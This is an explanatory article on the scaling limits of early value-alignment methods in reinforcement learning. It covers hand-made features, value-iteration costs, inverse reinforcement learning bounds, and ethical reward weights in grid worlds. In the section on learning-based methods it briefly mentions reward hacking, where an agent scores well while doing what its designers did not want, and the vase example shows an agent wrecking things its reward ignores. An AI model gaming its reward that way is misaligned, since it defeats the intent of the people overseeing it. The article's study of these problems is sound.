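# Why early methods for putting human values into reinforcement learning scaled poorly, and how hand-made state features limited them

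## Background: states, features, rewards and the ways values enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the largest total numerical reward. The reward normally measures success at a task, such as points in a game or parcels delivered. People who set the task usually care about other things too, such as avoiding injuries and property damage. Researchers call the problem of making an agent respect such concerns value alignment, and the field that treats it as a question of ethics is machine ethics.

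Before it became common to learn reward models from human judgements, researchers tried to put human values into reinforcement learning through extra reward terms, written rules, human demonstrations and clues that people leave in their surroundings. They tested many of these methods in very small simulated worlds, and two design choices explain much of why the methods stayed there. Some methods keep a separate entry for every situation the agent can be in. Others describe each situation by a short list of numbers that a designer picked for one environment. Such a list makes the reward far easier to learn, but it does little to reduce the computation needed to work out what to do, and it is rarely useful in a second environment.

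### A robot, a vase and a carpet

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the latest state holds all the information the agent needs for its decision, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi explain in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023). Some algorithms take the transition probabilities as input (known dynamics). Others, called model-free, use only the agent's experience.

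A robot is in a room of fifteen squares, arranged in three rows of five. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and the door is at the right end. A vase stands on the square halfway between. A carpet covers the three central squares of the top row, and the bottom row is bare floor. The robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and breaks the vase if it drives onto that square. A state has to record where the robot is and whether the vase is intact, which gives 15 × 2 = 30 states, although the one with the robot on the vase's square and the vase intact never occurs. Every move in this room has only one possible outcome. If a wheel could slip, P would spread the probability over several squares.

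A policy π gives the action to take in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …,

where s₁ is the state after the first move, and the agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected return. At γ = 0.9 a reward loses a tenth of its worth with each step of delay. The run ends at the door.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 10 for reaching the door and nothing for anything else. The straight route takes four moves, runs over the vase and returns 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Every route around the vase takes at least six moves and returns at most 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. The best policy therefore breaks the vase to save two moves. Without discounting (γ = 1), all these routes return 10 and the choice between them is arbitrary. The agent is indifferent to the vase in the exact sense that the vase's condition does not affect the return, so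 with discounting, any saving of time is enough reason to break it.

### The same reward as a table and as a weighted sum

The owner of the room would like to keep the vase and would prefer no wheel marks on the carpet. The most direct way to write down these preferences is a table with one reward for each state. Each cell in the table below lists the rewards for a row of five squares, from left to right.

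| Row of the room | Vase whole | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Top (carpet on the three central squares) | 0, −1, −1, −1, 0 | −2, −3, −3, −3, −2 |
| Middle (start, vase, door) | 0, 0, never occurs, 0, 10 | −2, −2, −2, −2, 8 |
| Bottom (bare floor) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 |

That makes thirty entries, and a designer or a learning algorithm has to supply each one separately, except the entry for the impossible state. No entry carries information about another, so an algorithm that has learned the penalty for a broken vase with the robot in the top left corner has to learn the penalty again for the robot one square further on.

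A state feature is a number computed from a state. Three of them are enough here: φ₁(s) is 1 if the robot is at the door and 0 otherwise, φ₂(s) is the number of broken vases, and φ₃(s) is 1 if the robot is on the carpet and 0 otherwise. A linear reward is a weighted sum of such features,

r(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + θ₃φ₃(s),

and the weights θ = (10, −2, −1) reproduce every entry of the table that can occur. Thirty parameters have become three. One observation of what a broken vase costs now settles the matter for all fifteen positions of the robot.

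Under this reward, the straight route earns 2.41, the shortest route over the carpet earns 3.47 and the shortest route over the bare floor earns 5.90, so the best policy goes round by the bottom row. The size of the weights matters as well as their sign. The vase penalty applies in three successive states on the straight route, and if it were less than about 0.57 per state, that route would earn the most. Programmers commonly set such weights by hand and adjust them until the behaviour looks right.

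There are still thirty states, however, and the agent still needs a good action in each one it may reach. The saving also depends on somebody having known in advance that doors, vases and carpets mattered. These are hand-made features, which a designer chose and programmed for this room. If the owner wants the robot to keep off a freshly waxed corner, the table's entries for that corner can be changed, but none of the three weights applies to it.

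### What counts as a human value

In the vase room, "human values" has so far meant two penalties. Much of the literature also uses the phrase for an ethical reward that the designer adds to the task reward or keeps beside it. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, first specify an ethical reward and then embed it in the environment where the agent learns. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective, so the designer can state how much task reward to give up for ethical reward.

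Other researchers write values as norms, which are rules about which actions are required, permitted or forbidden in a situation. The vase room would need only one norm, forbidding the agent from ever entering the vase's square. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor" that its designers wrote in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions that allows exceptions. The supervisor checks the agent's available actions against the norms and returns a reduced set for the agent to choose from. If no action fully complies, it returns a more relaxed set. The task reward can stay the same because the norms limit which actions the agent can choose.

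A further group of methods takes values from people's behaviour or judgements. Wu and Lin, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing. They combine a human policy with the agent's own, so the designer only has to specify the task and need not program many small ethical patterns. In the vase room, the data would be recordings of people walking to the door, nearly all of whom walk round the vase. But if the assumption is wrong, and most people cross the carpet in dirty shoes, the data will favour that too. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, also belongs to this group.

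The line between a value and a mere preference is loose in this work. In their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found examples such as a robot chef that learns to cook meals its owner will like, and an agent that learns to play Tetris while taking account of human preferences about where the colours go. They found it hard to see many such examples as specifically ethical. The two kinds of work presumably appear side by side because they use the same techniques.

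Moral values have to apply more widely than a taste in Tetris colours. Tennant and colleagues point out that moral preferences are general and abstract and ought to apply in a variety of situations, so an agent's moral reasoning has to work in many environments. A list of features written for a single room is poorly suited to this, even if it works perfectly in that room. Tennant and colleagues add that people dispute moral values, so it is often impossible to obtain a dataset with agreed correct answers.

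### Rules, data and mixtures of the two

Researchers often sort the methods by where their moral content comes from. Tennant and colleagues adopt the distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches from Wallach and others, and treat it as a continuum. Rule-based methods are at the top-down end, with experts stating the principles or constraints in advance. Data-driven methods are at the bottom-up end and learn from experience, demonstrations or human rankings without any stated principle. Hybrid methods combine an explicit principle with learning.

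A regulator can read rules and check an agent's conduct against them, but rules are hard to write for open-ended situations. Tennant and colleagues illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being. Nobody has yet defined "harm" for a robot in a way that works across many settings, because harm means such different things in each. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stands still because moving in either direction would bring it closer to breaking one law or another, and this puts its human colleagues in danger. Tennant and colleagues note that experimenters have reported similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots. Ranking the rules might resolve such conflicts, but people would then disagree about the ranking.

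Learning avoids some of this because it can pick up preferences that people hold but cannot formulate, and it can adapt as a society's norms change. With function approximation, which replaces a table with a parameterised function such as a neural network, an agent may also act sensibly in states it has never encountered. But learning requires a large amount of experience, usually in a simulator that somebody has to build and may build wrongly, and it does not guarantee the result. It can also lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward while doing something its designers did not want.

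The manifesto *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* argues that more researchers should work in the middle of the continuum, where it finds few existing systems. How many systems fall there depends on how they are classified, because a penalty written by a programmer can be seen as either a rule or a learning signal. Tennant and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a moral reward as hybrid, so the vase room with its hand-set weights would qualify. Vishwanath and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in machine ethics as usually bottom-up and sometimes hybrid, although over half of the papers in one of their tables alter the reward function.

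This way of sorting methods leaves out the features, which matter for scaling. An algorithm that infers the weights θ by watching the room's owner is data-driven, but a designer still has to write the features φ. A rule against entering the vase's square needs code that recognises the vase. Hand-made features and state-by-state enumeration therefore both occur along the whole continuum from rules to data, and moving towards data does not by itself remove either.

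### What researchers changed and where they tested it

The review by Vishwanath and colleagues is the best available overview of this work. They searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with any of eight other phrases, among them "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "value alignment", and got 605 hits. They kept journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024, then removed duplicates and off-topic papers, which left 62. A narrower filter for relevance to both machine ethics and reinforcement learning left 48, so the text gives two totals.

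A keyword search like this will miss researchers who worked on the same problem under another name, such as safety or avoiding side effects. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that a review of such a scattered field is unlikely to be exhaustive. The following counts group the papers they found by which part of the learner each one changes. A few papers appear in two rows.

| Part changed | What it does | Papers |
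|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Assigns the numbers that the agent tries to accumulate | 22 |
| Policy | Chooses the action in each state | 8 |
| Value function | Estimates the return to expect from a state or action | 3 |
| Objective function | Is the quantity that training optimises | 2 |
| Other | Includes the set of actions and the planning of paths | 4 |

The reward is thus by far the most common place for values to enter, and how a method represents its reward (as a table, a weighted sum of features or something richer) matters for much of the field. The review also sorts the papers by type of reinforcement learning. Multi-objective and inverse methods are prominent in its table but not a majority, although the review says that most researchers adopted them. The table lists 13 papers under multi-objective and 7 under inverse reinforcement learning, with one paper in both groups, against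 14 that use ordinary reinforcement learning and 10 entries of other kinds.

Contributions rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. Small environments and hand-written ethical rewards were evidently still in use then, even though deep reinforcement learning had long been available. "Early" therefore refers more to the type of method than to its date.

Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams shared very few of the settings in which they tested their agents. The main shared problem was dividing resources fairly among several agents, but even here the settings ranged from abstract foraging games on a grid to the distribution of water among communities. Grid worlds with forbidden areas were also common. Two papers used a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Four papers, all from one team, used a "public civility game" in which an agent finds rubbish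 in its path and should take it to a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents. Only two examples, simulations of a smart electricity grid and a financial market, were even moderately sophisticated.

Because the settings differed, researchers usually compared an ethical agent with a baseline that ignored ethics, and seldom with another team's ethical agent. Such a comparison can show that penalizing an agent for eating ghosts makes it eat fewer, but not which method is best or whether a method would work elsewhere. The choice of setting also brings in assumptions about what is ethical, which Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to state in their benchmarks. Hand-made features do not carry over between these settings. A count of eaten ghosts does not help the agent with the rubbish, and neither agent's features would protect the vase.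 Each team built its own small world and wrote features to match, so its experiments did not reveal this problem.

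## How cost grows with the number of states

Treating every state separately takes few resources in worlds this small. The vase room has 30 states, and a second vase would make it 60. Each further object that can be whole or broken doubles the count, because every existing state then has two versions. A grid of 10 by 10 squares with k such objects has 100 × 2^k states, or 102,400 for ten objects and about 105 million for twenty. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as the robot standing on an unbroken object, but with twenty objects they are only a tenth of the total.

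Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components in a state. The same growth occurs when a programmer divides continuous quantities into steps. For example, a robot arm with six joints, each divided into 100 positions, has 10¹² states, not counting any objects in front of it.

The number of reward features grows far more slowly. "Number of broken objects" is one feature no matter how many objects there are. If the owner values each of twenty objects differently, twenty features replace it, one for each object. Together with the door and the carpet, the reward then has 22 weights for 105 million states.

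### One sweep of value iteration

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can compute its best policy by value iteration, which the mathematician Richard Bellman devised in 1957. The algorithm keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return obtainable from each state. All estimates start at zero, and the algorithm repeatedly replaces each one using the rule

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γVₙ(s′)].

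A Bellman backup updates V(s), the value estimate for state s. For each action, it averages the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state over all possible next states, then sets V(s) to the highest average. A sweep backs up every state once, and after n sweeps V(s) is the best return obtainable in n moves.

In the vase room with weights (10, −2, −1), the estimate for the starting state stays at 0 for three sweeps. The fourth sweep raises it to 2.41, the return of the straight route over the vase, because no other route reaches the door in four moves. The sixth raises it to 5.90, the return of the route over the bare floor. A planner that stopped after four sweeps would break the vase even with a good reward function.

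Each backup sums over all next states for every action, so a sweep takes about |S|²|A| multiplications if any state can follow any other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that sweeps are faster when transitions are sparse, meaning each action has few possible outcomes. In the vase room, a sweep over the full table takes 30² × 4 = 3,600 multiplications, but each move has only one outcome, so 120 are enough. The table below repeats this calculation for the larger grid, with four actions and eight bytes per stored value.

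| Objects | States | Memory for V | Multiplications per sweep, dense | Multiplications per sweep, one outcome per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.8 MB | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.1 × 10⁵ |
| 20 | 1.05 × 10⁸ | 839 MB | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 1.07 × 10¹¹ | 859 GB | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10¹¹ |

At a billion multiplications per second, a dense sweep with twenty objects takes about seventeen months, and a sparse one takes less than half a second. Sparsity only postpones the problem, though, because every ten extra objects still multiply the work of a sparse sweep by about a thousand.

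The number of sweeps depends mainly on γ. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013, first published in 1995) that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A hundred sweeps leave less than 0.003 per cent of the initial error at γ = 0.9, but reaching the same accuracy at γ = 0.99 takes about 1,050 sweeps.

*Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (Chen and Wang, 2017) shows that any algorithm needs time on the order of |S|²|A| to find a nearly optimal policy reliably when the input is a transition table. The proof uses pairs of problems that differ in whether one action, taken in one state, leads to a good state or a bad one. An algorithm has to search a large part of the table to find that difference. If the input instead lets the algorithm draw sample next states immediately,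 the lower bound falls but remains proportional to |S|.

Littman and colleagues point out that the textbook description of these problems as solvable in polynomial time holds only when the input lists every state. A programmer can describe the grid with twenty objects in a few lines, but the time needed to solve it is exponential in the length of that description. They add that a planner can partly avoid this problem if the starting state is known, because it may find a good policy without considering the whole space. A robot that begins with every object intact and avoids them all visits only 80 states.

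### Memory, planning, experience and people

"Scaling" can refer to growth in any of four quantities. Memory is how many numbers an algorithm stores, and planning time is how much arithmetic it does with them. Environment samples are the moves an agent has to try when it isn't given the transition probabilities. Human input is what people supply, such as reward entries, demonstrations or comparisons. The literature uses "sample complexity" for both the number of moves an agent tries and the number of demonstrations, so the last two are easy to confuse.

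| Cost | With a separate reward for each state | With a linear reward on d features |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | \|S\| values, and up to \|S\|²\|A\| transition probabilities | The reward shrinks to d weights, the rest stays |
| Planning time | Up to \|S\|²\|A\| per sweep | The same |
| Environment samples | Typically proportional to \|S\|\|A\| | The same |
| Human input | Up to \|S\| reward entries | Grows with d |

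Hand-made reward features therefore save the most in the bottom row. Arora and Doshi describe two methods by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in which the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, regardless of the number of states. This is a large gain because a person's time is usually the scarcest of the four resources.

### Reward inference repeats the planning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually solves the planning problem many times, while a designer who writes the reward by hand needs to solve it only once. Arora and Doshi give a template that many of the methods follow: guess the weights, compute the best policy under that guess, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the weights and repeat. Computing the policy takes most of the time in each round.

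In the grid with twenty objects and one outcome per move, a hundred sweeps take about 42 seconds at a billion multiplications per second. Repeating this for a thousand candidate rewards takes nearly twelve hours. A thousand is a realistic number. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard Bayesian method, which estimates how probable each reward is given the demonstrations, may have to plan thousands of times. The search covers only 22 weights, but scoring each setting of the weights requires planning over the states to work out what a competent robot would do under it.

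When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to find each policy by trial and error, so repeatedly finding policies also uses up environment samples. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that in the worst case the usual algorithms need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of a run. With four actions and twenty steps, that is about a trillion. If the learner's practice runs start in states taken from the demonstrations, the number of interactions grows only polynomially with T. However, the learner then gets less practice at reaching those states by itself. An early mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case the resulting loss grows with the square of T. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix starts from demonstration states with ordinary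 starts in their practical algorithm, which was more efficient than standard inverse reinforcement learning on continuous control tasks.

Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning in another way, by searching over Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Computing Q from a reward requires planning, but computing the reward from Q is easy: the expected reward for a in s is Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state. Swamy and colleagues had already criticized earlier methods based on Q-values, which depend on the dynamics as well as the reward. Such methods put effort into learning the dynamics and then have to remove them. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that these methods would infer consistent rewards from demonstrations in environments with different dynamics, which is a serious drawback if the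 reward is meant to express a value that applies everywhere.

Human judgements can also replace some of the planning computation. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Brown and Niekum removed the inner planning step by using people's judgements about which of two demonstrations is better. This requires much less computation, but people have to make the comparisons.

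### Features that also describe the dynamics

So far the features have described only the reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study what happens when they describe the transitions as well. In their setting, the linear Markov decision process, a known list φ(s, a) of d features determines both:

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) and P(s′ | s, a) = μ(s′)·φ(s, a).

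The algorithm does not know the weights θ or the lists μ(s′), which may change from step to step in a run of H steps. Requiring the features to reproduce the transitions exactly is a very strong assumption. In the vase room, each move has a certain outcome, and the moves lead to 29 different states. Reproducing those transitions exactly takes at least 29 features, so the three reward features are far too few. Lazzati and colleagues call the assumptions too strong to apply consistently to real problems.

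Demonstrations alone never identify a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal. One response is to recover the feasible set, meaning all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, and choose among them later. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably estimates this set must observe the expert a number of times at least proportional to the number of states, |S|. This is true even in a linear Markov decision process, and even if the algorithm can query the expert's action in any state.

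*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), a longer paper by the same team, gives a short proof. An expert makes one decision in each of S states, choosing between actions a₁ and a₂. The only feature equals 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and its weight θ is between −1 and 1. If the expert chooses a₁ everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If she chooses a₂ in a single state, only θ = 0 fits. An algorithm that has seen only a₁ but has left even one state unchecked cannot determine which set is right.

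The demand for exactness causes the trouble here. Suppose all S states are equally likely and θ = 1. An expert who chooses a₂ in one state then loses 1/S on average, which is a millionth if there are a million states. This reward explains her behaviour almost perfectly, yet the feasible set excludes it. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership of the set with a measure of how badly a reward fits,

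C(r) = J*(r) − Jᴱ(r),

where J*(r) is the best expected return under r and Jᴱ(r) is the expert's. In their example, an expert who can have a muffin, a cake or a soup takes the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup misfits by only 0.01. A reward of 1 for the soup and −1 for the other two misfits by 2.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, tests whether a candidate reward r has C(r) below a chosen threshold. It first explores the environment, without using the demonstrations, to estimate J*(r). It estimates Jᴱ(r) from the demonstrations. The next table gives, up to logarithmic factors, the number of runs that suffice for accuracy ε when the algorithm must handle any candidate reward.

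| Setting | Expert demonstrations | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|
| No features | H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε² | H³\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| Features describe the reward only | H³d/ε² | H³\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| Features describe reward and dynamics | H³d/ε² | H⁵d²/ε² |

Most hand-made features belong in the middle row, because they remove |S| from the number of demonstrations needed but not from the amount of exploration. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, without linear dynamics, some environments require exploration proportional to |S||A| even to check a single reward. The number of states disappears from both columns only when the features describe how the world changes.

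The 2024 paper contains no experiments, and CATY-IRL can evaluate a proposed reward but does not generate one. The measure also does not capture how the expert feels about the options they passed over. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and −1 for the cake has a misfit of 0.01 too, even if the expert likes cake and hates soup.

Theory from 2025 has widened these results without removing the general dependence on |S|. *Reward Compatibility* extends the negative result to somewhat suboptimal experts and to several broader kinds of function approximation. It also extends the algorithm to a fixed dataset with no further exploration, but only for problems with finitely many states, and the bound again depends on |S|. Similarly, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that to estimate one of its rewards correctly, an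 algorithm has to identify every state and state-action pair that the expert's policy visits, so the demonstrations have to cover them all.

### Is this a problem of all reinforcement learning?

Much of this difficulty applies to reinforcement learning in general, because memory, planning time and environment samples grow with |S| whatever the reward is about. Chess also has far too many states for a table, though its rules contain no human values.

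Human values, however, often add to the number of states because they require the state to include more information. A robot that only has to reach the door of the 10 by 10 grid must track its position, which takes 100 states. If somebody also cares about the condition of the twenty objects, the state has to include that too, which multiplies the count by a million. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise adds the statuses of the people in its bridge environment to the state space. Rules about past conduct need an automaton to record what has happened, and some multi-objective planners store a set of value vectors for each state. A planner that is unsure of a person's hidden utility also has to consider the possible utilities.

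Human input is also a smaller problem in a game. A chess program can compute who has won as often as needed, but a person has to tell a robot that the vase matters. Even apart from human input, there is a theoretical difference. Linear dynamics are enough to make ordinary reinforcement learning efficient in large state spaces, but Lazzati and colleagues prove that they are not enough for recovering the feasible set. This difference depends on the goal, since the same assumption does allow checking one reward at a time with C(r).

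### What neural networks solved

For large state spaces such as chess, researchers often replace the table of Q-values with a neural network that takes the state as input, an approach that Vishwanath and colleagues describe under the name deep Q-learning. When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a and receives reward r, training adjusts the network's weights w so that Q_w(s, a) moves closer to

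r + γ maxₐ′ Q_w(s′, a′).

This is a Bellman backup for one state and one observed outcome. The memory required now depends on the size of the network, not on |S|. Adjusting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for similar states, so training does not have to sweep through all 105 million states of the larger grid, although the agent may still need a great deal of experience. The network does not reduce the need for human input. If an agent in the vase room is rewarded only for reaching the door, it learns to drive over the vase whether it uses a network or a table.

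A planner that uses a table can guarantee how close its policy is to the best one. Littman and colleagues give a stopping rule: once the largest change in a sweep is below ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the resulting policy is within ε of the best in every state. Checking this requires looking at every state, but an agent with a neural network can check only the states it samples, so it loses the exact guarantee.

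Guarantees about ethical behaviour can depend on such accuracy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combine the task reward and the ethical reward, with a weight chosen so that every optimal policy achieves as much of the ethical objective as possible. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, the method uses the smallest weight that works, and the guarantee covers a learning agent once its policy is close enough to optimal.

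In the vase room, the smallest penalty that protects the vase is about 0.57 per state. With a penalty of 0.58, the route around the vase earns 5.90 and the route over it earns 5.88. A tabular method can resolve a difference that small after enough sweeps. An agent whose network overestimates the route over the vase by 0.03 will break it, and its designers may be unable to detect the error beforehand. Raising the penalty to 2 widens the difference to about 3.5, but in a larger environment the designers would need to know roughly how wrong the network can be to choose a safe margin.

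A rule that blocks forbidden actions does not depend on accurate Q-values. The normative supervisor that Tennant and colleagues describe could be added to a neural network and still keep the robot off the vase's square, as long as its code always recognizes that square. If the robot sees the room through a camera, that code is likely to be a neural network too, with its own errors.

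## Values written by designers as rewards and rules

In the vase room, a designer can compare two routes to find that a penalty of 0.57 per state is just enough to keep the robot off the vase. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues automated this comparison for finite environments. Their method turns a written moral value into an ordinary reward function, from which an unmodified standard learning algorithm can learn ethical behaviour.

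### From a moral value to an ethical weight

One approach defines a moral value as a list of norms plus an evaluation function, which scores actions from −1 (strongly undermines the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). Norms alone would not be enough, because some acts, such as charity, are good without being a duty.

Both parts become rewards. The normative reward R_N is −1 for every norm that an action violates. The evaluative reward R_E equals the action's score if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a blameworthy act that no norm forbids costs the agent nothing. With R₀ as the task reward, the agent trains on

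R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

where w is the ethical weight. An ethical policy never violates a norm and collects as much evaluative reward as any policy can. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest w at which every optimal policy is ethical and does as well at the task as an ethical policy can. They want a small weight so that the new environment differs as little as possible from the original.

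Suppose one policy returns 10 for the task and −2 for ethics, and a more ethical one returns 7 and 1. If the ethical return has weight w, the second policy scores higher when 7 + w > 10 − 2w, which means w > 1. At exactly 1, both score 8 and the agent may learn either. The threshold is the task return lost divided by the ethical return gained, here 3/3. In the vase room, going round the vase lowers the task return by 1.39 and raises the ethical return by 2.44, so the threshold is 0.57.

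Such a weight always exists in a finite environment that has an ethical policy. As w rises, the ethical policy's total reward increases at a constant rate relative to that of each less ethical policy, and eventually exceeds them all.

Requiring that an ethical policy exist rules out moral dilemmas. If an agent can rescue a drowning person (+1) only by pushing somebody else into the water (−1), no policy satisfies both parts of the value. The sum R_N + R_E is then 0, the same as for doing nothing, although few people would call such a rescue equivalent to doing nothing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that when good arguments support every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would.

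### The public civility game

In the test case, two agents cross a small grid to their destinations, and a piece of rubbish blocks the path of the one that learns. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start. Each state records the positions of both agents and the rubbish. The learner receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. The value of civility consists of a norm against hitting the other agent with the rubbish and a score of 1 for putting the rubbish in a bin.

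Only three policies are optimal for some weight.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Obey the norm and do no more | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The last threshold is (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, which learns a table of Q-values by trial and error. The agent settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 runs.

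The weight of 7 depends on distances, the task reward and the discount factor, so it does not measure how much civility matters, and a designer cannot set it once and reuse it. The discount factor γ in this experiment is 0.7, and the returns are consistent with runs of four moves under the uncivil policy and six under the civil one. The agent reaches the bin on its fifth move, when a reward of 1 is worth only 0.7⁴ = 0.24. If γ were 0.9, the same three policies would need a weight of only about 3.6.

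A network also has little room for error, because at a weight of 7.1 the civil policy beats the merely obedient one by only 0.012.

### A set of values for every state

To find the weight, the designer first has to know which policies are optimal for some weight. An ordinary planner cannot find these policies because it needs the weight at the outset to tell which action is better. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives an example of what goes wrong if a planner keeps only one average for each action. The returns for two objectives are (0, 4) for the first action and (4, 0) for the second. The third action leads to a state where the agent can choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). A planner that has tried both continuations equally often records (3, 3) for the third action. If only the second objective matters, it will pick the first action and get 4, although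 the third could have brought 6.

Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, avoids the mistake by storing a set of return vectors for each state and each state-action pair. For runs of a fixed length without discounting, the backups are

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = prune(all vectors in Q(s, a), for every a).

Here R(s, a) is a vector with one reward for each objective, while Q(s, a) and V(s) are sets of vectors. Adding two sets means adding every vector in one to every vector in the other. Pruning removes a vector if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For linear weights, the planner can also drop vectors that no weights would make optimal. The remaining vectors form the convex hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate w from the two vectors in the hull with the highest ethical returns.

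The additions require a lot of computation. If an action can lead to four different states and each has five vectors, the method must form 5⁴ = 625 sums. Four such actions give 2,500 candidates for a single state, where ordinary value iteration would compare four numbers. If each action has only one outcome, there are 20 candidates, but memory is still a problem. Storing twenty two-number vectors for each state of the grid with twenty objects takes about 34 gigabytes, forty times as much as storing single values.

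Painter and colleagues measured the effect of scale with a simulated submarine that trades the value of treasure against the time to reach it. They compared convex hull value iteration with their own tree search, which stores sets only for the states it visits. To guarantee the complete set, value iteration needs one backup for every state at every time step. On a map 30 columns wide, value iteration found the complete set first, although the tree search led early. With a limit of 25,000 backups, the tree search found more of the set on maps of 40 columns or more.

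An incomplete set of policies is useful for a robot that balances battery life against speed. It is less suitable for finding an ethical weight, because the search may have missed the policy that determines the threshold. If the search in the civility game had missed the obedient policy, comparing the civil policy with the uncivil one would have given a weight of about 5.5. At that weight, the agent learns to obey the norm but does not learn to use the bin every time.

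*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) also describes a version that computes only part of the convex hull. The thesis applies the design process to a conversational agent that surveys players during a game and must get as much information as possible while asking respectfully. The agent learned to do both, though with a simulated user.

### Neural networks in place of the sets

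A neural network can replace the stored sets if it takes the weights as an additional input. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024), a survey, describes a family of methods that train such a network on randomly chosen weights so that it can give a good policy for any of them. Envelope Q-learning, one of the best known of these methods, consistently outperformed earlier networks of this kind.

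For weights **w**, the network in envelope Q-learning outputs a vector Q(s, a, **w**) with one return for each objective. After a move from s to s′, the algorithm searches the next actions a′ and a sample of other weights **w**′ for the vector Q(s′, a′, **w**′) that has the highest weighted sum under **w**. It discounts this vector, adds the reward vector just received, and moves Q(s, a, **w**) towards the result. What the network learns under one set of weights can thus improve its policy under another. The method is named after the envelope, which is the upper boundary of all these weighted sums.

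However, the ethical weight no longer has a guarantee. If a network in the civility game estimates the ethical return of the obedient policy as 0.11 instead of 0.12, the calculated threshold is 0.84/0.13, or about 6.5. An agent trained with that weight learns the obedient policy, and the designer has no exact figure to check the estimate against.

Adding more values also adds more objectives. Deschamps and colleagues point out that the search space grows exponentially with the number of objectives, which is a problem for most multi-objective algorithms. Rodriguez-Soto and others have extended ethical environments to several values and, in 2023, to several agents, but the multi-agent version still has only two objectives, one for the individual's goal and one for ethics.

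### A new weight for every map

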